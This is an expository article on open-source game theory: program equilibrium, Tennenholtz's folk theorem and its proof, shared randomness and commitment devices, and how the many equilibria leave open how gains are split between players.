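# How Gains Are Divided When Programs Can Read Each Other's Source Code: The Folk Theorem and the Problem of Many Equilibria

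## Games played by programs that read each other

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. In its simplest models, players choose their actions at the same time and in private, so no player can make its action depend on another's. Open-source game theory removes that restriction by having each player submit a computer program instead of an action. Each program receives the source code of the others as input, then chooses its player's action.

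When programs can read each other, players can make conditional promises that the other side can check. Two people who decide in private may each promise to cooperate if the other does, but each has reason to doubt the other's promise. A submitted program is open to inspection, and its owner cannot change it once play begins. Mutual cooperation can therefore be stable in games where the ordinary theory predicts conflict. Many other outcomes can also be stable, including some that heavily favour one player, and the theory does not determine which outcome the players will reach or how they will divide the gains.

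"Program" has a broad meaning here. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which gave the field its central concept, Tennenholtz had in mind software agents that act for a user, such as eBay's early, simple automatic bidding proxies. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) adds company bylaws, governmental constitutions and the weights of AI models. A law that takes effect only if a neighbouring country passes a matching law has the same structure, and so does a smart contract, a publicly readable program on a blockchain that carries out its own terms. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives more everyday examples. A shop that promises to match any competitor's advertised price has published a rule whose result depends on the competitor's advertisement, and someone who signs a contract commits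 to honouring it only if the other party does the same.

How closely any of these fits the theory depends on how much each side can see. Duclaux and colleagues consider full access to the other program a strong assumption, since in practice one party may be able to query a model without seeing its weights. When source code is available, language models can make some use of it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the source code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time even without the comments and class names that might have revealed the answer.

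### The Prisoner's Dilemma without programs

The usual first example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the following payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
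| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 therefore gets one unit more by defecting in either case. The same holds for player 2, so both defect and each gets 1.

Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A player who switches to cooperation while the other defects lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

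An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no player can do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection is not efficient, since (3, 3) is better for both. Mutual cooperation is efficient, but so are (4, 0) and (0, 4), so an efficient outcome need not be fair.

A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 hurts player 1 most by defecting, and player 1's best response is to defect too, which gives it a payoff of 1. Player 2 cannot lower this by randomising, because if it cooperates with probability *q*, player 1 can defect and expect 1 + 3*q*, which is lowest when *q* is zero. The minimax payoff is therefore 1 for each player. An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives every player at least its minimax payoff. Mutual cooperation is individually rational, but the outcome (4,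 0) is not, because player 2 could secure 1 by defecting.

### Replacing actions with programs

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action in an ordinary game, called the *base game*. Here the base game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own program.

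Suppose both players submit this program: if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect. This program has several names in the literature, including "Cooperate with Copies" and "CliqueBot". It is the simplest case of a *copy-comparison program*, which plays its part in an agreed outcome if the other program's text is identical to its own, and punishes otherwise.

When both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits any other program, its text differs from that of player 2's program, so player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 3. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and it produces mutual cooperation in a game that the players play only once.

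Player 1 still does better by defecting against any fixed action by player 2, as in the earlier argument for defection. But player 2's action now depends on which program player 1 submits. Player 1 gets the payoff of 4 only by defecting while player 2 cooperates, and no program that player 1 could submit produces that outcome.

A program cannot simply store a copy of its whole text to compare with the opponent's, because the copy would have to be as long as the program that contains it. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by assuming that the computer holds both programs as files and that the programming language has an expression for "my program". J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) showed that a program can manage without these assumptions. His algorithm is a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's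 text begins with the quoted words and that the rest of it is those same words in quotation marks. Only an exact copy passes both checks. Howard included a working version in BASIC as an appendix.

He also noticed a drawback of requiring an exact match. Adding a few spaces to the program produces a second program that cooperates with its own copies just as well, but when the two versions meet, the comparison fails and both defect.

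Programs in these games respond to each other's text because rules that refer directly to the other player's action may not determine any outcome. If one player's rule is "do what the other does" and the other's is "do the opposite of what the other does", no pair of actions satisfies both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains. If both rules are "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them, so the rules don't determine which occurs. Kalai and colleagues give a commercial example in which two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, and no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. A program's text is complete before anything runs, so another program can always respond to it. That program must still finish running and output an action. Tennenholtz guarantees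 this by allowing no loops in his programming language, but programs that simulate each other or search for proofs about each other need other safeguards.

Cooperation in the program game is possible but not guaranteed. If both players submit programs that ignore their input and always defect, each gets 1. Neither can earn more than 1 by switching programs, because the other program always defects, so this pair is also a program equilibrium. Access to source code adds equilibria without removing the old ones. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which the players do not randomise reappears in the program game, with constant programs in place of the actions.

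Kalai and colleagues give an example in which a bad equilibrium remains even though a cooperative one exists. Two people negotiating a divorce face the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer or go without. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. Whatever the other side does, hiring the flexible lawyer is at least as good for a client as any other choice, and it is strictly better against another flexible lawyer. Two flexible lawyers form a cooperative equilibrium, but two tough lawyers also form an equilibrium, because a client facing a tough lawyer gets at most 1 whichever lawyer they hire.

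### Where the idea came from

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, trace the idea that a player may gain by conditioning its choice on an opponent's to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining. Nigel Howard made the first systematic attempt to develop the idea, in a 1971 book on what he called metagames. He arranged the rules in levels to avoid circularity. The bottom level is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. One level up, one player chooses a response to each of the other's two actions, which gives four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, imitate, and do the opposite. At the next level, the other player chooses a response to each of those four rules, and cooperation becomes an equilibrium for the first time. In that equilibrium, one player imitates, while the other cooperates with an imitator and defects against the other three rules. The Stanford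 Encyclopedia raises the question of how the players would settle which level they are playing at and who takes which role.

Programs made the hierarchy unnecessary. R. Preston McAfee described a self-recognising program in an unpublished paper of 1984. J. V. Howard (not the Howard of the metagames) reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's work only when his own article was about to go to print. Howard credited the idea to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their own code numbers written on their foreheads. To show the advantage of self-recognition, Howard imagined a tournament between five self-recognising programs and five that always defect, in which each program meets every other once. With his payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection), a program that always defects scores 9 points from its nine opponents.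 A self-recognising program scores 13, with 2 points from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors.

Howard was partly trying to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's earlier argument that two perfectly rational players must reason alike and should therefore both cooperate. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), Rubinstein used Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, to separate the defensible version of this argument from the others. When both players adopt the rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me", it yields a definite action because a machine can recognise its own description, whereas "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" does not. In 2004, Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium and presented it as a rigorous way to implement the conditional moves that earlier writers on the Prisoner's Dilemma had discussed. He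 and Rubinstein each proved a version of the folk theorem for games beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, under which programs can sustain almost any individually rational outcome.

### A game with something to divide

The problem of division is hard to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the only outcome with the highest total payoff, 6 units, also gives the two players equal shares. If they move from (3, 3) towards (4, 0), player 2 loses three units for every unit that player 1 gains, so an unequal division looks wasteful as well as unfair.

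Kalai and colleagues give a better example, which they call fight-or-relinquish. For instance, two players might both claim a prize worth 10. If one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets the whole prize. If both fight, the conflict destroys most of the value and each gets 2. If both relinquish, neither gets anything.

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
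| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better than relinquishing whatever the other player does: it gives a player 2 instead of 0 if the other fights, and 10 instead of 0 if the other relinquishes. So in the ordinary game both fight and each gets 2. Each player's minimax payoff is also 2. If player 2 fights with probability *q*, player 1 can fight and expect 2*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 8*q*, which player 2 minimizes by fighting for certain. The payoff pairs (10, 0) and (0, 10) are therefore not individually rational, because the player who relinquishes gets 0 but could guarantee 2 by fighting.

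No cell of the table gives both players more than 2, so both can expect more than 2 only if they randomise. A payoff profile (a list of one payoff for each player) is *feasible* if some way of playing the base game produces it, on average where chance is involved. If each player tosses a separate coin to decide whether to fight, all four cells are equally likely and each player expects (2 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3. Half the time the outcome is wasteful, because both players fight or both relinquish. If both programs can read the same coin, player 1 can fight and player 2 relinquish on heads, and they can swap on tails. This avoids the wasteful outcomes, and each player expects 5. *Shared randomness* is a random signal that all the programs can read and use to coordinate their actions. Even with it, (6, 6) is not feasible, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 10.

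The *surplus* is what the players can gain together over their minimax payoffs, here 10 − 4 = 6 units. A *split* is a division of those 6 units between the two players. Shared randomness makes every split available. If the signal awards the prize to player 1 with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are 10*p* and 10(1 − *p*), and both players receive at least 2 as long as *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. At *p* = 0.8 the payoffs are (8, 2), and player 1 gets the whole surplus. At *p* = 0.5 they are (5, 5), and each player gets 3 units of surplus. At *p* = 0.2 they are (2, 8), and player 2 gets the whole surplus. All these outcomes are efficient, and moving from one to another gives one player exactly as much as the other loses.

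## The folk theorem and its proof

A *folk theorem* is a result showing that a very wide range of payoffs can occur in equilibrium. The name comes from the study of repeated games, where theorists knew the original result before anyone published a proof. In Tennenholtz's version for program games, a payoff profile can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and the players can produce it by randomising independently.

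To put this in symbols, call a probability distribution over a player's actions a *mixed strategy*. "Fight with probability 5/8" is a mixed strategy in fight-or-relinquish. Let *s* be a list of mixed strategies, one per player, and let *u*ᵢ(*s*) be player *i*'s expected payoff when each player draws its action separately. Player *i*'s minimax payoff is

*v*ᵢ = min max *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ),

where the other players choose their strategies *s*₋ᵢ to minimise, and player *i* then chooses *s*ᵢ to maximise. A profile (*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) is a program equilibrium payoff exactly when some *s* satisfies *u*ᵢ(*s*) = *w*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ for every player. The inequality is not strict, so an equilibrium can leave a player with nothing beyond its minimax payoff.

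Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate the theorem in this if-and-only-if form, for games restricted to programs that halt.

### Tennenholtz's program

In Tennenholtz's small programming language, a program can store mixed strategies, test whether two texts are equal, branch on the answer, and play a mixed strategy. When a program plays a mixed strategy, the computer draws an action with the stated probabilities. The other programs can respond to its text but not to the action drawn.

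Suppose the players of fight-or-relinquish agree that each will fight with probability 5/8, which gives each an expected payoff of 3.125. Tennenholtz's program for this agreement amounts to the following steps.

1. Store player 2's punishment of player 1: fight.
2. Store player 1's punishment of player 2: fight.
3. Store player 1's agreed strategy: fight with probability 5/8.
4. Store player 2's agreed strategy: fight with probability 5/8.
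5. If I am not player 1, and player 1's text differs from mine, play the punishment of player 1 and stop.
6. If I am not player 2, and player 2's text differs from mine, play the punishment of player 2 and stop.
7. Play my own agreed strategy and stop.

Both players submit this exact text. Player 1's copy skips step 5, finds at step 6 that the texts match, and plays player 1's agreed strategy. Player 2's copy likewise finds that the texts match and plays player 2's agreed strategy.

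Identical programs can still give the players different instructions, because the language has an expression for the index of the player who submitted the program. The same design therefore also works for unequal agreements. For example, if step 3 stores 3/4 and step 4 stores 1/2, the payoffs are (4.5, 2).

With *n* players, the program stores *n* agreed strategies and *n*(*n* − 1) punishments, because each player needs an instruction for punishing each of the others. That makes nine stored strategies for three players and a hundred for ten. The program checks the other players in numerical order and punishes the first one whose text differs. If two players deviate together, the rest punish only the one with the lower number. The theorem still holds, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time.

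### Why no lone deviation pays

Suppose player *i* submits a different program and everyone else submits the agreed one. Each of the other programs detects that *i*'s text differs from its own and plays its stored punishment of *i*. Together these punishments hold *i* to its minimax payoff, so *i* expects at most *v*ᵢ whatever its program outputs. It would have received *w*ᵢ by submitting the agreed program, and *w*ᵢ is at least *v*ᵢ, so the deviation cannot raise its payoff.

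The argument covers every text, including altered copies that behave like the original. It also covers a program that reads its opponents' text and works out the best response to the punishment, because the minimax payoff already assumes that the player best-responds. Tennenholtz assigns a very low payoff to any player who submits text that the computer cannot run, which rules out that deviation.

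This half of the proof shows that the players can sustain any individually rational profile of mixed strategies. The argument is the same for every such profile except for the strategies stored in the program.

### Why no payoff below minimax survives

Tennenholtz's printed proof stops at this construction. The converse, that program equilibria produce no other payoffs, follows from the limits of his language.

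The payoffs are always feasible. Each program outputs a mixed strategy and the computer draws from each one separately, so the payoffs are those of some list of independent mixed strategies.

To prove individual rationality, suppose that player 1 expects less than 2 in some program equilibrium of fight-or-relinquish. Player 2's program can test whether player 1's text equals its own, but the language gives it no other way to examine that text, so it must fight with the same probability *q* against every text that differs from its own. Player 1 can therefore submit a program that always fights, adding an idle command if necessary to make the text different from player 2's. Player 1 then expects 10 − 8*q*, which is at least 2 and therefore an improvement, so the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium.

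The same argument works in any game. Player *i* chooses a text that differs from everyone else's, which fixes the outcome of every comparison the other programs can make. Those programs then play some fixed list of independent strategies *s*₋ᵢ, and *i*'s best response to that list earns at least *v*ᵢ, because *v*ᵢ is the least a best response can earn.

In a richer language, a program could analyse an unfamiliar program's source code and tailor its punishment to it. With two players, this cannot force a player below its minimax payoff, as long as its program's random draws stay hidden. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least that payoff whatever the other does, so the player can always submit a program that ignores its input and plays this strategy.

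A second game from Kalai and colleagues shows why the draws must stay hidden. They modify fight-or-relinquish by giving each player two styles of fighting. If both players fight and their styles differ, one player (the trend setter) gets 3 and the other (the copier) gets 1. If the styles match, these payoffs are swapped. The trend setter can secure 2 on average by tossing a coin to choose its style. If the copier could see the result of the toss, it would match the style and hold the trend setter to 1.

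The lowest payoff a player can receive in equilibrium depends on what the other player can observe. Bastianello and Ismail study conditional strategies that respond to the other player's actual action, so the floor in their two-player folk theorem is the *maximin* payoff, the most a player can guarantee when the opponent replies to the action that player has chosen. The trend setter's maximin payoff is 1.

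### What independent randomisation leaves out

Tennenholtz's theorem covers only the profiles that Cooper and colleagues call feasible *without correlation*, which the players can reach by drawing their actions independently. Other profiles are feasible only *with correlation*, meaning that the players need shared randomness to reach them. The two sets differ greatly in fight-or-relinquish.

Let player 1 fight with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*. Player 1 earns something only when it fights, and then it gets 2 if player 2 also fights and 10 otherwise. The expected payoffs are

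*u*₁ = *p*[2*q* + 10(1 − *q*)] = 10*p* − 8*pq*,

*u*₂ = 10*q* − 8*pq*.

The players' expected payoffs differ by 10(*p* − *q*), so they are equal only if *p* = *q*. Each player then expects 10*p* − 8*p*². This is highest at *p* = 5/8, where its slope, 10 − 16*p*, is zero and each player gets 6.25 − 3.125 = 3.125. Even then, exactly one player fights in only 30 cases out of 64. Both fight in 25 cases, and in the other 9 neither fights and nobody gets the prize.

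Now suppose that player 1 wants as much as possible while leaving player 2 with its minimax payoff of 2. Setting *u*₂ = 2 gives *q* = 1/(5 − 4*p*), and player 1's payoff becomes

*u*₁ = 10*p* − 8*p*/(5 − 4*p*).

The slope is 10 − 40/(5 − 4*p*)², which is zero when 5 − 4*p* = 2. So *p* = 3/4 and *q* = 1/2, and player 1 gets 7.5 − 3 = 4.5.

A short calculation gives all the best outcomes between these two. With *t* = *p* + *q* and *d* = *p* − *q*, the total payoff is 10*t* − 4*t*² + 4*d*², which for any given *d* is largest at *t* = 5/4. The best pairs therefore lie on a curve that runs from (4.5, 2) through (3.125, 3.125) to (2, 4.5). The total never exceeds 6.5, so the players capture at most 2.5 of the 6 units of surplus.

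The curve bends inwards. If the players could toss a common fair coin to choose between its two ends, each would expect 3.25, which is better than the 3.125 they get from the best equal arrangement. They cannot do this without a common coin. Tennenholtz acknowledges in a footnote that his result involves no "convex hull" of programs, meaning the set of all averages of the outcomes that programs can reach, and he leaves mixtures of programs for further study. He points out in another footnote that real computers store probabilities only to a finite precision, so a program can store 5/8 exactly in three binary digits but can only approximate 1/3.

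A shared signal, such as a coin flip, removes the waste. The players keep the text comparison and the punishments, but replace the agreed mixed strategies with an instruction to award the prize to player 1 on heads and to player 2 on tails. The expected payoffs are (5, 5) with a fair coin and (8, 2) if the coin lands heads 80% of the time, while a player who submits a different program expects at most 2.

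The players must submit their programs before they see the signal. If the coin lands heads, player 2 is due to receive 0, whereas a program that always fights would earn it 2. The agreement is individually rational only in expectation, and it holds because player 2 cannot change its program once the coin has landed.

A shared signal also does not help without conditional programs. In Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, players receive signals from a common source and then choose their actions freely. Kalai and colleagues observe that fight-or-relinquish has only one correlated equilibrium payoff, (2, 2), because a player told to relinquish always gains by fighting. The table shows the best results the players can sustain under each arrangement.

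| What the players have | Best equal payoffs | Best payoffs for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions only | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ordinary actions and a shared signal | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Programs | 3.125, 3.125 | 4.5, 2 |
| Programs and a shared signal | 5, 5 | 8, 2 |

When programs can use a shared signal, the sustainable payoff pairs fill the triangle with corners (2, 2), (8, 2) and (2, 8). Programs that randomise independently reach about 15% of the triangle's area and none of the efficient splits along its outer edge.

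### A lottery that neither side controls

A shared signal seems to require a trusted source of randomness. Kalai and colleagues prove a *commitment folk theorem* for two players that needs no such source. In their model, each player picks a *commitment device*, an abstract counterpart of a program, which selects an action in response to the other player's device. They construct a single menu of devices that supports every individually rational payoff pair, including those that require correlated actions.

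Each device on the menu has three parts: a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. The joint plan assigns a probability to each cell of the payoff table. If both devices have the same plan, the model adds the two numbers, discards the whole-number part of the sum, and uses the remaining fraction to select a cell. If the plans differ, each player takes their fall-back action.

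Suppose both players name the plan for (8, 2). Under this plan, player 1 gets the prize if the fraction is below 0.8, and player 2 gets it otherwise. If player 1's number is 0.7 and player 2's is 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the fraction is 0.3, so player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If player 2 had chosen 0.2, the fraction would have been 0.9 and player 2 would have gotten the prize.

In equilibrium each player draws its number at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The two numbers are like turns of a dial whose circumference is 1. If one player turns the dial by a random amount, it is equally likely to stop anywhere, whatever fixed turn the other player adds. The sum therefore works as a fair lottery as long as one player draws at random, and neither player can improve its chances by choosing its number carefully.

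Naming a different plan does not help either, because the deviator then faces the other player's fall-back action, drawn from that player's minimax strategy, and expects at most the deviator's own minimax payoff. Changing only the fall-back action has no effect while the plans match. Since no deviation raises a player's expected payoff, the players can sustain (5, 5), (8, 2) and every other point of the triangle.

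The lottery works only if the numbers stay secret. A program that could read player 1's number would always choose a reply that wins the prize for player 2, such as 0.2 against 0.7. Kalai and colleagues prevent this by excluding devices that can use the other player's number in any way except through the sum. Their theorem therefore applies to a carefully chosen set of devices and does not carry over directly to programs with unrestricted access to each other's text.

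They suggest a cryptographic remedy for when the players can see each other's submissions. Each player submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract awards the prize according to whether the two counts match. Counting the prime factors of such a number is thought to be practically impossible for anyone except the person who constructed it. Each player can prove its count afterwards by revealing the factors.

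Kalai and colleagues' devices, which output definite actions, are simpler than Tennenholtz's programs but can reach a larger set of payoffs, because the players randomise when they choose their devices. Tennenholtz's programs output mixed strategies, but his theorem covers only equilibria in which each player submits a single program with certainty.

Commitment in their model is also *voluntary*. For each action in the base game, the menu includes a neutral device that plays that action whatever the other device is, so a player can opt out and play the original game. The other player's device can detect the opt-out but not the chosen action, because it cannot distinguish one neutral device from another. The cooperative outcomes therefore do not depend on anyone forcing the players into a new game. A program game with fully readable code gives no such privacy, because the other program can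 read and respond to even a program that always fights.

The menu is infinite. Kalai and colleagues show that most games need an infinite menu if every payoff pair is to be available exactly. A finite menu suffices only when the feasible and individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and in fight-or-relinquish they form a triangle. A finite menu can still come close if its plans use only probabilities that are multiples of 1/*n*. With *n* = 10, it supports seven efficient splits of the 6 units of surplus, from (8, 2) to (2, 8) in steps of one unit.

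### Three or more players

With more than two players, the minimax payoff depends on whether the punishers can coordinate. Suppose a courier leaves a building by one of two doors while two guards each choose a door to watch. The courier gets 0 if both guards are at her door and 4 otherwise. If each guard tosses a separate coin, both are at her door with probability 1/4, so she expects 3. The guards can't do better while choosing independently. If they choose the left door with probabilities *a* and *b*, they catch her with probability *ab* if she goes left and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) if she goes right. She can pick the door with the smaller probability, which is never above 1/4. But if the guards toss one coin between them and go to the same door, they catch her half the time and she expects 2.

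An outcome that gives the courier 2.5 is therefore individually rational if the guards can correlate their punishment, but not if they must act independently. Tennenholtz defines individual rationality using independent punishment. Cooper and colleagues do too, even in their version of the program game where all programs read a common random sequence. To correlate their punishment effectively, the guards need a signal hidden from the courier, since her program could read a public one and choose the other door.

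Kalai and colleagues say that their technique extends to any number of players with correlated punishment, because the punishers can run a joint lottery. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper that preceded the published version, treats the visibility of devices as a modeling choice. Every device might be visible to all the others, or a coalition might have devices that only its own members' devices can see, and this choice can change the set of equilibrium payoffs.

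The floor disappears in Bastianello and Ismail's model when there are four or more players. There, if a set of conditional rules fails to determine an outcome, everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. Players can therefore support any action profile as an equilibrium outcome, however low someone's payoff, by adopting rules that fail to determine an outcome if any single player deviates. Program games keep the floor because each program outputs an action whatever the others do, so a lone player can always fall back on its best response.

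### Private information

So far everyone has known everyone else's payoffs. Forges, in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), lets players make conditional commitments after each has learned something private. The equilibrium payoffs must still be feasible, and individually rational for each player given what it knows, but they must also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player can gain by acting as if its private information were different. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, remove this last condition by letting devices reveal verified information to some devices and withhold it from others. In their example, two countries are close to war over territory, and one may be militarily strong or weak. An inspection would prove its strength but also expose a weak point to attack, so a strong country refuses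 to be inspected unconditionally. If an agreement relied on the country's word instead, a weak country could claim a strong country's share. With conditional revelation, the country admits inspectors only if the other side's device commits to a division that reflects its true strength and to leaving the weak point alone. Lying then gains nothing, because the division depends on verified information. If a player submits a different device, the others punish it and do not reveal their own information to it.

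### Comparison with repeated games

Under the folk theorem for repeated games, if patient enough players play the same base game repeatedly, their equilibrium payoffs are all the individually rational payoffs they can reach by averaging over its outcomes. For two players, Kalai and colleagues obtain the same set from a single play. Tennenholtz describes program equilibrium as a way to apply the ideas behind folk theorems to one-shot games.

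In repeated fight-or-relinquish, the players can take turns winning the prize, for an average of 5 each per round. If a player fights out of turn, the other fights in every later round. This threat works only if the players care enough about later rounds. Let a payoff in the next round be worth δ times the same payoff now. A player whose turn it is to relinquish expects 0 now, 10 in the next round, 0 in the one after and so on, which is worth 10δ/(1 − δ²). By fighting instead, it gets 2 in this and every later round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ). Relinquishing is at least as good if δ is 1/4 or more.

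An unequal division requires more patience from the player who gets less. If player 2 wins only every fourth round, the average payoffs are (7.5, 2.5), and player 2 must sometimes go three rounds without a payoff before its turn. By the same calculation, it is willing to wait only if δ is at least about 0.87.

Programs remove this requirement. In the repeated game, a player who fights out of turn gains 2 units in that round before the punishment begins, and only the loss of later payoffs can deter the player. In the program game, the other program reads the deviator's code before choosing an action, so it punishes the deviation in the same play and the deviator has no initial gain. Given a shared signal, the players can sustain either (7.5, 2.5) or (5, 5) in a single play, however little they care about the future.

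The two theorems can give different sets of payoffs when players have private information. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* examines a class of games in which each player privately knows its own payoffs. In these games, every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game is also available as a cooperative solution of the one-shot game, but the reverse does not hold.

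## Why choosing a program amounts to choosing a split

The proof of the folk theorem uses the same program for every agreement and changes only the strategies stored in it. A player who submits a copy-comparison program must therefore still choose which strategies to store. In fight-or-relinquish, that choice determines how much of the surplus each player gets.

### One number in each program

A *split program* is a copy-comparison program with one split written into it. For fight-or-relinquish, let P(*s*) be the following program, where *s* is a number between 0 and 1.

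1. If the other program's text differs from mine, fight and stop.
2. Read the shared signal, a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the signal is below *s*, fight as player 1 or relinquish as player 2.
4. Otherwise, relinquish as player 1 or fight as player 2.

If both players submit P(*s*), player 1 wins the prize with probability *s* and player 2 wins it otherwise, so their expected payoffs are 10*s* and 10 − 10*s*. If they submit split programs with different numbers, the programs don't match, so both fight and each player gets 2.

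A player who switches to a different program expects at most 2. Both shares are at least 2 for every *s* from 0.2 to 0.8, so each of these values gives a program equilibrium. For values between these endpoints, the equilibrium is *strict*, meaning that a player who switches to any other program does worse. At *s* = 0.8, player 2 gets 2 whether or not it matches, but if it switches, player 1's payoff falls from 8 to 2.

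| *s* | Payoffs if both submit P(*s*) | Player 1's surplus | Player 2's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2, 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 3, 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 7, 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8, 2 | 6 | 0 |

A player who deviates receives its minimax payoff, so it loses exactly its share of the surplus. Equilibrium requires only that neither player would gain by deviating, which holds whether a player's share is a tenth of a unit or six units. The condition therefore allows a range of splits without ranking them. The size of the loss matters in theories that add noise or learning, but not in the definition of program equilibrium.

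The players rank the values of *s* in opposite orders, since one gains exactly what the other loses. Both want to submit the same program, but they disagree about which one. Writing a split program requires choosing *s*, which determines how the gains are divided.

### The cost of leaving the number open

Suppose the players may submit only P(0.3) or P(0.7), and they choose without consulting each other.

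| | Player 2 submits P(0.3) | Player 2 submits P(0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits P(0.3)** | 3, 7 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 submits P(0.7)** | 2, 2 | 7, 3 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, the players randomise. Let *q* be the probability that player 2 submits P(0.7). Player 1 expects 7*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 5*q* from P(0.7) and 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − *q* from P(0.3). Player 1 randomises only if these are equal, so *q* = 1/6, and player 2 submits P(0.3) with probability 5/6. By the same calculation, player 1 submits P(0.7) with probability 5/6.

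Of 36 equally likely cases, both players submit P(0.7) in five and P(0.3) in another five. In 25 cases each submits its own favourite, and in the remaining case each submits the other's. The programs therefore match in only 10 of the 36 cases, and each player's expected payoff is 2 + 5/6, or about 2.83. Under either agreement, the less favoured player would get 3, so each player would do better to accept the agreement it likes less for certain than to leave the choice open in this way.

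The randomised equilibrium is the only one in this small game that treats the players alike, though it is not a forecast of what they will do. If they have no basis for deciding whose favourite should prevail, they have no reason to choose one matching pair over the other.

Having more options can make the problem worse. Let the players choose among 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and consider the equilibrium in which they use all five numbers. To keep player 1 indifferent, player 2 must choose each number with a probability inversely proportional to the surplus it gives player 1, which is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units. Player 1's expected gain over its minimax payoff is then

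1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 60/137 ≈ 0.44.

Player 2's gain is the same, so each expects about 2.44, and their programs match only about 15% of the time. The equal split is now available, and both players submitting P(0.5) is also an equilibrium. But the equilibrium condition gives them no reason to expect that outcome over the others.

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, define a *bargaining problem* as a situation in which players disagree about which efficient and stable outcome they want, and risk an outcome that is worse for everyone if they fail to agree. Their example comes from a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players earn points for controlling territory while keeping few military units. On a simplified board, two players border the same neutral province. In one efficient equilibrium, the first player occupies the province and the second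 stays out, and in another they swap roles. In both, everyone then disbands their armies, and the players act again only to punish someone who breaks the arrangement. Each neighbour prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the province. As in the choice between P(0.3) and P(0.7), the threat of punishment can enforce either arrangement but doesn't help the players choose one.

### Signing the same contract

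Kalai and colleagues compare choosing a commitment device to a sale in a real-estate office. The agent has a large, possibly infinite, stock of contracts, and the buyer and seller may each sign any of them. The sale goes through only if both sign the same contract.

Suppose the seller would accept $400,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $460,000, so the sale creates a surplus of $60,000. For every price in that range, it is an equilibrium for both to sign the contract with that price. Once one of them has signed the $410,000 contract, the other can trade at that price or not at all. The price plays the role of *s*. A buyer who chooses a contract is choosing how much of the $60,000 to ask for, even though all the contracts have the same form and enforcement clause.

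The arrangement is technically decentralised, since each party signs on its own. Kalai and colleagues point out that it still requires "a high degree of coordination" because there are so many equilibria. They find it hard to imagine that the buyer and seller would sign the same contract without talking first. The buyer and seller care about the price, so their problem is harder than that of two drivers choosing a side of the road, who need not care which side they choose.

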